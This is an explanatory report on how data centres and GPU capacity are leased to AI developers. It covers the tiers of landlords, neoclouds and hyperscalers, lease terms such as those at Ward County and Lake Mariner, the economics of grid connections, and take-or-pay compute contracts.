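# The business of leasing data centres and GPU capacity to AI developers

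## The companies between the power supply and the AI developer

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models and sell access to them. This requires very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres with the electricity and cooling to run them, and many developers rent this capacity instead of owning it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned large data centres, and both bought computing from cloud companies. The rental business has several tiers. One company may own the land and the grid connection while another owns the chips, and the developer may never deal with the landlord.

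The chip is usually a GPU (graphics processing unit). Its thousands of small cores calculate in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running a model. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, manufacturers such as TSMC of Taiwan make them, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. One GPU is far too small for a large model, so operators connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster, and a customer can spread a single job across the whole cluster. Operators usually charge by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

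Two kinds of company sell GPU-hours: hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud and internet companies, and neoclouds, whose main business is renting out GPU capacity. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 61% of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 2% of the same market.

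| Layer | Usual owner | Who pays the owner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Landlord, often a former bitcoin miner | Neocloud or hyperscaler | Ionic Digital, TeraWulf, Galaxy |
| Building and cooling | Landlord or property fund; sometimes the tenant fits it out | Neocloud or hyperscaler | Core Scientific, Applied Digital, EdgeConneX |
| Servers and network | Neocloud or hyperscaler | AI developer, or another cloud company | CoreWeave, Nebius, Oracle |
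| Cloud software | Usually the owner of the servers | The same customer, often in the same bill | CoreWeave, Amazon, Together AI |
| AI model | AI developer | Businesses and consumers | OpenAI, Anthropic |

### One GPU-hour in West Texas

A site in Ward County, Texas, has a different company at nearly every layer. *Neoclouds*, a mid-2026 survey of the sector by the newsletter Measured AI, sets out who owns what.

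Ionic Digital, the company closest to the power supply, owns the land and the substation that connects it to the regional transmission network. It came out of the bankruptcy of Celsius Mining in January 2024 and mined bitcoin in Ward County until the last quarter of 2025. Almost anyone with money can put up a large building, but grid connections are scarce, and a tenant at a site that already draws hundreds of megawatts doesn't have to queue for one.

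Nscale, a neocloud with a British parent company, leases the site and pays for construction itself. Elsewhere, the landlord often delivers a finished building with cooling installed. Cooling now limits where neoclouds can operate, because the newest GPU racks give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling, which few existing buildings can supply. According to Analysys Mason's *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years*, this is why most neoclouds lease space in someone else's data centre, frequently one that the landlord builds to their specification.

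The equipment inside the building has a different owner. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, along with the CPUs, storage and network cables needed to make them a cluster. Software assigns jobs to the machines, keeps customers separate from one another, and finds and isolates servers that fail. Some large customers do much of this work themselves, but for smaller customers it is a good part of what the cloud company sells.

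The buyer of the Ward County capacity is Microsoft, with deliveries planned from the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft can run its own products on the GPUs or sell the capacity on to its cloud customers, AI developers among them. So the money comes down the chain in steps: a developer or other end customer pays Microsoft, Microsoft pays Nscale, and Nscale pays Ionic for the site and its suppliers for the chips. (Nvidia also guarantees part of Nscale's rent, which makes the supplier of the chips a party to the building lease.)

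Companies in this trade state the size of a site in megawatts of either gross power or IT load. Gross power is everything the site can draw. IT load, or "critical IT", is the part that reaches the computers, while the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. The Ward County lease covers 323 megawatts of gross power after an amendment in February 2026. *Neoclouds* assumes a ratio of gross power to IT load of 1.4, which would give the site about 231 megawatts of IT load. At Galaxy's Helios campus, also in Texas, the planned figures are 800 megawatts of gross power and 526 of IT load. A site described in gross megawatts can therefore look about 50% larger than an identical site described by its IT load.

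When Nscale announced its 104,000 GPUs, the lease stood at 234 megawatts, or about 2.25 kilowatts of gross power per GPU. Running one GPU at full draw for an hour therefore uses about 2.25 kilowatt-hours, including cooling and the GPU's share of the building's other power use. At the site's electricity price of around five cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about eleven cents. If every GPU ran continuously, the site would produce about 911 million GPU-hours a year.

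Other sites divide the layers differently. Crusoe, a neocloud that began in the energy business, built the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Each of the eight buildings there can hold up to 50,000 GPUs on a single network. In October 2024 Crusoe sold 92.3% of the joint venture that owns the campus to the real-estate arm of the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the campus, supplies and installs the GPUs, and runs them for OpenAI. Crusoe acted as a property developer in Abilene, though it has its own GPU cloud in other cities.

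This makes it hard to sort whole companies into types, and safer to ask who owns each site. *海内外云厂商发展与现状（四）*, a Chinese brokerage report (Zhang and Liu, 2026), divides neoclouds into those that build nearly all their own data centres (Crusoe and IREN), those that mix building and leasing (Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius), and those that lease everything (DigitalOcean and Together AI). The scheme is useful but fits the firms loosely. *Neoclouds* counts 49 CoreWeave data centres at the end of March 2026, essentially all leased, with the first self-built one still to come. Nscale leases in Texas but owns its campus in West Virginia.

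Hyperscalers compete with neoclouds but also rent GPUs from them. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 because it needed GPUs faster than it could install them. Some AI developers also rent out their spare chips.

### Three transactions with one name

Press reports use "leasing capacity" for at least three different transactions, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge who owns the chips.

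A company can rent a building with space, power and usually cooling, and bring its own computers. A building with little more than the structure and the grid connection is called a powered shell, while renting space that is ready for the tenant's machines is called colocation. Landlords quote rent per kilowatt per month, and neoclouds typically sign for 10 to 15 years. Leases vary enormously in size. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, entered Kansas City in November 2024 with about five megawatts in a colocation facility, less than a fiftieth of what Nscale leases in Ward County.

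A customer can also rent a whole cluster for several years. The cloud company owns, installs and maintains the GPUs, and the customer gets exclusive use of most or all of them. Large AI developers mostly rent this way, since a training run needs thousands of connected GPUs on a known date. They negotiate the contract privately with the cloud company, and the customer usually has to pay whether or not it uses the machines.

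Finally, anyone with a credit card can rent a single GPU, or a server with eight, by the hour. Cloud companies publish these prices, and some bill by the minute or the second. The customers are mainly start-ups, researchers and software developers. This market is the easiest to observe, but its prices are only a limited guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic pays, because large contracts are negotiated and confidential.

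Two of these transactions often involve the same data centre. In Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne owns the land and is putting up a building, which Nebius leases. Microsoft has a five-year agreement with Nebius for more than 100,000 GPUs inside it. Nebius and Microsoft can both be accurately described as leasing capacity in Vineland, but adding the two leases together would count the same capacity twice.

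### From cryptocurrency to AI

Many of these companies began in cryptocurrency mining, which means running calculations to earn newly issued coins. Like AI, mining needs cheap power and large halls of hardware. Ethereum miners already owned GPUs that they could offer to AI developers, while bitcoin miners could offer only their sites, because their chips can do nothing but mine bitcoin.

CoreWeave began by mining Ethereum. Its founders were three commodities traders who started mining as a hobby (Goldman, 2024, *An AI company you never heard of just raised $1 billion*). They ordered two Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, then filled a garage and a warehouse with components, and in 2017 started a company called Atlantic Crypto. When coin prices collapsed two years later, they renamed it CoreWeave and bought as many GPUs as they could from struggling miners. They were betting that AI would eventually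 need the chips, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street’s A.I. Bellwether* (2025).

In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no miners, which ended CoreWeave's original business, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Block points out that CoreWeave already had some AI customers by then. During 2023 demand for GPUs far exceeded what the hyperscalers could supply. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the specialists supplied scarce chips at short notice and could charge more for them than the hyperscalers. CoreWeave's revenue rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

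Nvidia helped the neoclouds by allocating scarce chips to them. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the hyperscalers, its biggest customers, also design their own chips to replace Nvidia's, and neoclouds do not. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) describes this contrast in the market of late 2026, but it probably mattered in 2023 as well.

The bitcoin miners in this business have mostly become landlords. Core Scientific has hosted CoreWeave since 2019 and now leases it about 590 megawatts of capacity across five sites. TeraWulf, Cipher Digital, Hut 8 and Galaxy have made similar conversions from mining to leasing.

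Some of these companies did not start in crypto. Lambda, founded in 2012, spent a decade selling GPU machines and cloud time to researchers. Nebius is what remained of the Russian internet company Yandex after it sold its Russian businesses in 2024. Like CoreWeave, both were willing to commit to GPUs in 2023 and 2024 and had little other business to protect.

### How large the sector is

There is no official count of neocloud revenue, and private estimates differ by more than their precision suggests. The most reliable starting point is Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026), which puts revenue at $9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and more than $25 billion for the full year. For 2026, *Neoclouds* gives the best figure, about $12 billion a quarter at mid-year, equivalent to $48 billion a year.

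The two estimates are roughly compatible. Synergy expects average growth of 58% a year to 2031, which would take $25 billion to about $40 billion in one year. A total of $40 billion to $50 billion for 2026 therefore seems reasonable. It could be higher, since the largest firm, CoreWeave, is growing much faster than 58%. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

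Much of the disagreement comes from firms defining the market differently. Synergy includes generative AI platforms and high-density data-centre space as well as GPU rental, and it lists Core Scientific among the leading neoclouds. Core Scientific is CoreWeave's landlord, so Synergy's total may count some of CoreWeave's revenue twice, once when customers pay CoreWeave and again when CoreWeave pays rent. ABI Research's *GPUaaS Revenue for Neocloud Providers* puts GPU rental by neoclouds at $42 billion in 2025, well above Synergy's figure, even though Synergy's category sounds broader. But Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on rented AI infrastructure from all providers, including hyperscalers, would be only $42.3 billion in 2026.

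Forecasts for 2030 vary more widely. ABI Research forecasts nearly $250 billion and *Neoclouds* forecasts $300 billion. Synergy forecast $180 billion in October 2025, but its updated growth path six months later implied about $250 billion. In June, Gartner (2026) forecast that neoclouds would take 20% of a $267 billion market, or about $53 billion. If the *Neoclouds* estimate of current revenue is right, the sector would pass that figure within months, so Gartner is either using a much narrower definition or forecasting far too little.

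Revenue also understates how much capacity is coming. In 2026 Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Together, those commitments are more than the whole sector is likely to earn this year. Nvidia's sales show the same build-up. Tunguz puts its data-centre sales to neoclouds and leading AI developers at $47.5 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026. Not all of that went to neoclouds, but it is about four times what they were collecting from customers each quarter at mid-year.

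## How data-centre buildings are leased

The landlord of an AI data centre secures land and power, signs a tenant, borrows against the lease, builds, hands over the building and collects rent, usually in that order. Large tenants will not sign until the landlord has secured power, and few lenders will fund construction without a signed lease.

### From land to rent

A landlord buying a data-centre site is largely paying for access to electricity. In 2026 Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that leases buildings to CoreWeave, bought land and power in Hunt County, Texas, for about $233 million. It expects the site to support about 430 megawatts of gross power, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has approved a schedule for connecting it. Core Scientific's intangible assets rose by about $218 million in the second quarter, so most of the price was probably for the right to draw power rather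 than the land.

The developer next signs a tenant, often before the building is finished. The property broker CBRE counted 7,481 megawatts under construction in the eight main North American markets in the first half of 2026. Tenants had already committed to 80.4% of it, up from 74.3% a year earlier. *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, from the rival broker JLL, reports that tenants have taken 95% of the development pipeline.

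A signed lease lets the landlord borrow. If the tenant's credit is weak, the landlord often sells high-yield bonds. CBRE counted 12 such issues in the first half of 2026, worth about $27.8 billion. The largest was $5.7 billion at a yield of 6.25%, for a 430-megawatt campus in Indiana that the neocloud Fluidstack has leased in full. Other developers take construction loans, as Related Digital and Blackstone did to raise $16 billion for a campus in Michigan with Oracle as the tenant. Once the building is full and the rent is coming in, the landlord can refinance with long-term debt secured on the property.

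Landlords hand over leased capacity in stages. By early November 2026, CoreWeave was paying for 485 of the 590 megawatts it leases from Core Scientific, and roughly another 100 were being tested before transfer (Ehsan, 2026, *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*).

### Who pays for what

In a powered shell the tenant pays for the cooling and the electrical equipment, while in colocation the landlord does.

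Leases also differ in who pays the running costs. A triple-net lease requires the tenant to pay property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. Under the older "modified gross" lease, the landlord covers at least some of those costs out of the rent, and the tenant pays for electricity separately. CBRE reports that colocation landlords are beginning to switch to triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays for any rise in taxes or insurance premiums.

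Landlords usually bill tenants for electricity at cost, an arrangement called a pass-through. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific (2026) billed its colocation customers $35.1 million for power and recorded the same amount as a cost. Some landlords now also set a minimum amount of electricity that the tenant must pay for. According to CBRE, these "take or pay" minimums range from 60% to 85% of the power allocated to the tenant. A tenant allocated 100 megawatts with a 60% minimum pays for 60 megawatts even if its machines draw only 40.

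Who pays for construction varies. Nscale is paying for its own building in Ward County. TeraWulf, whose lease is described below, builds for its tenant. Core Scientific's tenant appears to be financing part of the work in advance. At the end of June, Core Scientific's balance sheet carried $654 million of deferred revenue, which is money for services it had yet to deliver, and a receivable labelled "customer funding".

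### Rents and vacancy

The average asking rent for a small block of 250 to 500 kilowatts in the main markets was $196.25 per kilowatt per month at the end of 2025, according to CBRE. It rose 4.3% in the first half of 2026, which would put it at about $205, and CBRE forecast that it would pass $215. Large tenants tend to pay less per kilowatt. In Northern Virginia, the biggest market, CBRE gives a range of $160 to $185 for ten megawatts or more.

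Almost no space is available to rent at these prices, with vacancy across the main markets at 1.4% in mid-2026. Northern Virginia had 10.8 megawatts free out of about 4,500, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), and Hillsboro, Oregon, had 1.1 megawatts. Gordon Dolven, who runs CBRE's data-centre research in the Americas, told Channel Dive that tenants should start looking three years ahead.

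CBRE benefits when tenants expect a shortage, because they sign sooner and it earns commissions on leases, including at least $30 million on the TeraWulf deal below. JLL has the same interest, so its agreement with CBRE is weaker evidence than it seems. The vacancy figures are probably right, since so much space is committed before construction finishes. The quoted rents are a less reliable guide to AI leases, because former cryptocurrency miners mostly lease out entire buildings, often far from the established markets, at privately negotiated rents.

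### A lease at Lake Mariner

TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner turned landlord, runs the Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York on land it holds under a 35-year ground lease. In August 2025 it announced that a subsidiary had leased two buildings there to Fluidstack. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), its report to the US securities regulator, sets out the main terms.

Fluidstack is leasing two buildings that a TeraWulf subsidiary is constructing, with delivery planned in two phases during 2026. The lease covers the structures and all the equipment and fixtures in them. Together, the buildings provide more than 200 megawatts of critical IT load. Fluidstack pays rent on each building for ten years from its completion date.

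The rent is about $3.7 billion over the ten years, or $370 million a year, a figure that Blockworks' *Google involved in BTC miner TeraWulf's 'standout' hosting deal* also reports. Project Homelab's *TeraWulf Signs 200 MW 10 Year AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*, a rough copy of the company's announcement, adds that this is a modified gross lease with annual increases. TeraWulf expected to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt on construction, or $1.6 billion to $2 billion for 200 megawatts. It also expected to keep 85% of the rent, about $315 million a year, after paying the site's running costs. If both forecasts hold, the site will earn 16% to 20% of its construction cost each year before interest and head-office expenses. That is well above the 6.25% yield on the Indiana bonds, but both forecasts are TeraWulf's own, from the day it announced the deal.

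Fluidstack can extend the lease twice, for five years each time, which would bring total rent to about $8.7 billion. Rent would be $3.7 billion in the first decade and $5 billion in the second. If it rises at a constant rate throughout, the annual increase is about 3%.

If TeraWulf delivers a building late, the main harm is that rent starts later while interest on the construction debt keeps accumulating. The total rent is not reduced, because the ten-year term begins at completion. The filing's summary of the leases lists no penalty for delay, but the attached share agreement refers to an "Outside Completion Date", so there is a deadline. In commercial property, missing such a date often gives the tenant a right to cancel. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent, but only from the date each lease begins, so the guarantee does not cover a building that never opens.

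If Fluidstack defaults, some of the companies that provide equipment for the site can cover the missed payment, and in certain circumstances they can take over the lease. TeraWulf could then get a new tenant without having to look for one.

Fluidstack leased a third building within days. The three leases together cover more than 360 megawatts and are worth about $6.7 billion over ten years, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025).

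Companies often announce the total rent, which makes long leases look better. Dividing the total by years and megawatts makes the contracts easier to compare. The table adds three others: Core Scientific's leases to CoreWeave and to the chip maker AMD, and a 25-year commitment by Fluidstack at Abernathy, Texas, described in Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*.

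| Landlord and tenant | Capacity | Term | Total rent | Average per MW per year | Average per kW per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, CoreWeave | 590 MW | 12 years | $10.2 billion | $1.44 million | $120 |
| Core Scientific, AMD | about 530 MW | 15 years | over $14 billion | $1.76 million | $147 |
| TeraWulf, Fluidstack (Lake Mariner, first two buildings) | over 200 MW | 10 years | $3.7 billion | $1.85 million | $154 |
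| TeraWulf joint venture, Fluidstack (Abernathy) | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $2.26 million | $188 |

Much of the reason Abernathy's average rent is the highest may be that its lease is longer. If rent rises 3% a year, the average over 25 years is about 46% above the starting rent, compared with 15% over ten years. With those increases, both Fluidstack deals would start at around $130 per kilowatt per month.

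### What the landlord leaves to the tenant

The tenant earns far more from each megawatt than the landlord does. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, April 2026) put annual revenue per megawatt at about $1.4 million for Core Scientific, the landlord, and $10 million to $12 million for CoreWeave, the tenant.

In mid-July, Core Scientific was billing for 437 megawatts, which it valued at about $635 million a year, or $1.45 million per megawatt. This seems to exclude electricity. Colocation revenue in the third quarter was $215.4 million, equivalent to $862 million a year, which is nearly $1.8 million per megawatt even when divided by the 485 megawatts the company was billing for in November. Electricity made up about a quarter of colocation revenue in the second quarter, roughly enough to account for the difference.

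CoreWeave's figure now looks a little high. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, or $14.6 billion annualised. Global Data Center Hub reports that its active power grew by about 200 megawatts in the quarter to just over 1,700, so it averaged about 1,600 megawatts and earned about $9 million per megawatt on an annualised basis. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2025 gives about $10.5 million. CoreWeave has been switching on power quickly, and some of the new capacity probably did not earn a full quarter's revenue. The result also depends heavily on which measure of power is used. Bajarin's follow-up in June, *Neoclouds: The Backlog Quality Test*, gives $18.5 million per megawatt for CoreWeave on active power and $5.3 million on contracted power.

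CoreWeave takes in roughly six times as much per megawatt as it pays its landlord, Core Scientific, in rent. With the rest it has to buy the GPUs, run the software, pay interest on its debt and find new customers when contracts end. It also bears the loss if the chips become obsolete early. Core Scientific pays interest on its own debt but has no GPUs to buy or replace. Its gross margin on colocation was 79% in the second quarter, excluding the electricity it passes on.

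This explains why miners want to be landlords. In that quarter, Core Scientific's own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million. By the third quarter, colocation supplied 92% of its revenue, up from 18% a year earlier. Ehsan reports that management expects to stop mining by the end of 2026.

The landlord also takes risks. Core Scientific's debt roughly doubled in the second quarter, to about $4.3 billion, and CoreWeave is currently its only paying colocation tenant. AMD's leases don't begin until 2027. If CoreWeave stopped paying, Core Scientific would still own well-connected buildings in a tight market, but it would have no other colocation income while it looked for a replacement. CBRE notes that landlords with many AI tenants are becoming choosier about tenants' credit.

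### Why a grid connection is scarce

Even a well-funded site can wait years for a grid connection. According to Bajarin, switchgear can take a year to arrive, transformers more than two years, and a high-voltage substation often three to five. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has reported 137 new requests from large users, totalling about 140,000 megawatts of potential demand by 2036. Many of those projects will never be built, but they all take up the operator's time.

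What is it worth to skip the wait? Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, attempt an answer in a model published in November. They compare four ways to power an AI data centre at locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an on-site gas plant, and two designs of solar panels with batteries. To the cost of energy they add the value of the computing lost while the site waits for power:

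value of lost computing = idle GPUs × hours of waiting × price of a GPU-hour

At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a rental index price for Nvidia's H100, a year's delay for 100,000 GPUs would cost about $2.1 billion. The site would need about 131 megawatts, and a year of electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour would cost less than $70 million. On these numbers, a developer would be better off accepting very expensive power if it arrives sooner.

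In the model, the grid is generally the cheapest source of power if delays are ignored. But a grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region, while solar and batteries take two years to build. When the value of computing lost to delays is included, the better solar design is cheapest in 85% of locations, even though its electricity costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, over five times the price at the grid-connected site in Ward County. If gas plants take three years instead of four, the solar share falls to about 55%. The grid is still cheapest where power is cheap and the queue is fairly short, as in East Texas and Georgia, and in Maine, which has poor sunshine but the fastest connections in the country.

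The formula probably overstates the cost of waiting. It counts the whole rental price of each GPU-hour as lost, but a company that knows its building will be late can often delay buying the chips, and then it loses only the profit. In the median location, solar and the grid break even at $1.61 per GPU-hour, so an operator whose profit is below that might do better to wait for the grid. Newkirk and colleagues also used queues of power plants seeking to connect as a proxy for data centres' waiting times.

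Site prices also suggest a discount. The formula implies that the Hunt County site could hold about 330,000 GPUs and that each year of delay would cost nearly $7 billion. Core Scientific paid $233 million for the site, which equals the cost of about twelve days of delay. Either buyers value time at much less than the study assumes, or sellers capture very little of the value of the time saved.

### When the building is late

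A late building usually costs the tenant more than the landlord. If 200 megawatts arrive six months late, a landlord charging Lake Mariner's rent would wait for about $185 million. A neocloud earning $9 million per megawatt a year would miss about $900 million of revenue, and it may already have bought the GPUs, which lose value in storage. The landlord has less at stake but also less money to cover a delay, because it owes interest on money it borrowed against rent that hasn't started.

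A delay at one building can disrupt even a large tenant. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its forecast of that year's capital spending by about 40%, to between $12 billion and $14 billion, because a data centre owned by another company was behind schedule, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The new range implies that about $9 billion of planned spending was delayed, most of it until the following quarter. A year later CoreWeave had contracts for over 4,600 megawatts of power and was running about 1,700.

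Older data centres cool their servers with air, and CBRE reports that converting one to liquid cooling can delay a tenant's move-in by more than six months.

### Local opposition

Data-centre landlords increasingly need local residents' consent. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including twelve partial bans and five outright bans, three of them in Ohio. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments. Voters' main concerns included electricity bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

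The figure of 40 out of 41 probably overstates national opposition, because these questions tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Developers with sites in those places still have to deal with that opposition. CBRE now ranks local approval alongside power as a constraint on where developers can build.

A ban on new construction makes existing buildings scarcer and should raise their rents when leases come up for renewal. But a landlord whose share price depends on expansion could lose a great deal, since it may have paid for land and a place in the grid queue before the vote. Core Scientific, for example, plans to add 1,500 megawatts at each of two campuses, in Muskogee, Oklahoma, and Pecos, Texas. Tenants would face higher rents or have fewer buildings to choose from.

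State governments have been adding their own charges. Virginia introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026. At full power, the tax comes to about $8 per kilowatt per month, or roughly 5% of the rent for a large block in Northern Virginia. The tenant is likely to pay it if the lease passes electricity costs through.

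## How computing capacity is contracted

A neocloud that leases a building for 10 to 15 years owes the rent whether or not it has customers, and it has usually also borrowed to buy the chips. It therefore tries to sign customers to long commitments before the machines are running. Customers with committed contracts provided 96% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for its March 2025 stock-market listing.

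### The terms of a multi-year contract

Listed companies disclose the main terms of their largest contracts. In November 2025 IREN, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to supply Microsoft with a cluster of Nvidia GB300 GPUs in Childress, Texas, for five years. Microsoft would pay about $9.7 billion, including 20% in advance, and could end the contract if IREN missed its delivery dates. IREN ordered the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion.

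A contract for GPU capacity specifies the model and number of chips, and usually the network that connects them, because GPUs on a slow network are of little use for training. Naming the chip model protects the customer from receiving older chips than it paid for. But unless it has negotiated a right to upgrade, a customer with a five-year contract for GB300s will still have them in the fifth year, when its competitors may be renting much faster chips.

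Large clusters arrive in batches, each with its own delivery date. The customer tests each batch before accepting it, and regular payments normally start once it accepts. By then, the cloud company may have been paying rent on the building and interest on the loans for the chips for months.

From acceptance, the contract is usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved GPUs whether or not it uses them. For example, an AI developer that reserves 10,000 GPUs for four years at $2.50 per GPU-hour would owe that rate on all 10,000 for the full term, even if some sat idle.

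annual payment = 10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $219 million

The developer owes $876 million over four years, regardless of how much it uses the GPUs. If it keeps them busy only 70% of the time, each hour it uses effectively costs $3.57. The cloud company collects the same amount either way and saves a little electricity when GPUs are idle. The developer must keep paying $2.50 an hour even if market rents fall to $1.50, and the cloud company must keep supplying GPUs at that price even if rents rise to $4.

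Take-or-pay moves the risk of weak demand from the cloud company to its customer, but only while the customer can pay. A developer that runs out of money will probably ask for a lower price or a smaller cluster. The cloud company can sue for the unpaid amount, but it may recover only a fraction if the developer goes bankrupt. It would also have to rent the GPUs to someone else at the market price at that time.

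The cloud company promises in return to keep the machines available for a stated share of the time. A promise of 99% allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month, while 99.9% allows 43 minutes. The contract's definition of downtime matters as much as the percentage, because hardware in a large cluster fails often. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs. One broken server can stop a job running on thousands of others. If the contract counts only the broken server as unavailable, the cloud company can meet its target in a month when the customer lost a lot of work, so customers also negotiate over spare servers and repair times.

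The usual remedy for missing the target is a service credit, which reduces a later bill. The 10,000-GPU cluster above costs $18 million for a 30-day month. If the cloud company promised 99% availability and delivered 97%, a credit proportional to the shortfall would be $360,000. This would refund the customer for GPUs it couldn't use, but wouldn't cover a delayed model or the salaries of researchers who were waiting.

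A cloud company that delivers late can lose the whole contract, as the Microsoft and IREN terms show. Customers don't always cancel, particularly when GPUs are scarce and a replacement cluster would arrive even later. When a late building delayed CoreWeave in autumn 2025, the company told investors that the affected customer had agreed to move the delivery schedule and the end date, so the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave still received the money later than it had planned. According to Alpha Spread, its managers blamed the construction of powered shells rather than a lack of electricity, and described the problem as common across the industry.

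When the contract ends, the cloud company normally keeps the GPUs and can rent them out again, so it gains or loses depending on whether they are still in demand. A right to renew at a fixed price favours the customer, who will renew only if the market price is higher. Such a right would have been valuable in the third quarter of 2026, when CoreWeave was charging 30% to 50% more for its older GPUs than in the previous quarter.

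### Customers as lenders

Cloud companies also ask large customers to pay part of the contract before delivery, which reduces how much the companies have to borrow. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus put the typical prepayment at 15% to 25% of a contract's total value. Microsoft's 20% prepayment to IREN was about $1.9 billion, a third of the price of the equipment from Dell.

In the example above, a 20% prepayment on the $876 million contract is about $175 million. If the cloud company credits it against the bills in equal amounts over four years, the outstanding balance averages half that, or about $88 million. The cloud company would save about $28 million of interest over the term, roughly 3% of the contract's value, if it borrowed at 7.9%, the average cost of CoreWeave's debt in the third quarter of 2026. The customer could reasonably ask for a discount of about that size, or somewhat more if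 it pays long before delivery.

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's deferred revenue, which includes these customer advances, rose by $2.127 billion. Its operating cash flow was $1.975 billion and would have been slightly negative without the advances. Global Data Center Hub concludes that customers are becoming important lenders to CoreWeave.

However, the money that customers owed to CoreWeave also rose, by $1.741 billion. Subtracting this leaves less than $400 million of net new funding from customers. Some invoices may appear in both figures, if CoreWeave had billed for an advance and not yet received it. The company spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment in the same quarter and still borrowed most of what it needed.

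CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors to expect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Managers added that more than $3 billion of this relates to machines that are already running. It isn't obvious why customers would pay early for those. They are probably getting a discount or priority for future chips in return, though CoreWeave has not disclosed any price concessions.

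A customer that prepays takes on a risk that a lender would normally carry. If the cloud company fails before delivering, the customer has to claim its money back, probably behind lenders who hold the GPUs as security. Microsoft could absorb such a loss, but a start-up might lose much of the cash it had raised. The cloud company can meet its obligation to a prepaying customer only by supplying working GPUs, so construction delays are a problem even after it has been paid.

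### Shorter commitments

Cloud companies also sell GPUs to customers who cannot promise to pay for five years. These customers can rent by the hour or sign contracts for a few months or a year, usually on the same take-or-pay basis as longer contracts. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners list spare machines and set their own prices. Hardware quality varies more on a marketplace, and the renter may know little about who owns the machine.

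| Type of rental | Usual commitment | Payment for idle GPUs | Typical customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year cluster | Two to five years, sometimes longer | Yes | Large AI developers, hyperscalers |
| Short reservation | A few weeks to a year | Yes | Start-ups training a model, companies with a funded project |
| On-demand | None | Only while the customer holds the machine | Researchers, software developers, inference companies at busy times |
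| Interruptible | None, and the provider can take the machine back | Only while the customer holds the machine | Anyone whose job can stop and restart |
| Marketplace | Hours to months | Depends on the listing | Small firms, students, hobbyists |

The length of a contract doesn't always follow its size. SpaceX, for instance, rents out capacity on 90-day terms.

A developer that trains its own models can plan when it will need GPUs. An inference company runs finished models for other businesses, often charging by the token (a fragment of text). Its needs are harder to predict because its customers can usually leave at short notice. If it signs a four-year contract for GPUs, it takes on four years of fixed costs even though its revenue could disappear in a month. Its competitors can also rent newer chips that produce more tokens per dollar, which pushes down the price it can charge while its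 rent stays the same.

Demand for inference also rises and falls during the day. Suppose a company needs 1,000 GPUs at its busiest hour, 400 at its quietest and 600 on average, and can reserve GPUs at $2.50 an hour or rent them on demand at $4.

- Reserving all 1,000 costs $60,000 a day.
- Renting everything on demand costs $57,600.
- Reserving 400 and renting the rest on demand costs $43,200.

Combining reserved and on-demand GPUs is 28% cheaper in this example than reserving them all. In general, reserving one more GPU saves money if the share of time the company will use it is greater than the reserved price divided by the on-demand price, which is 62.5% here. A company that expects its traffic or the rental price to fall should reserve fewer GPUs than this rule implies.

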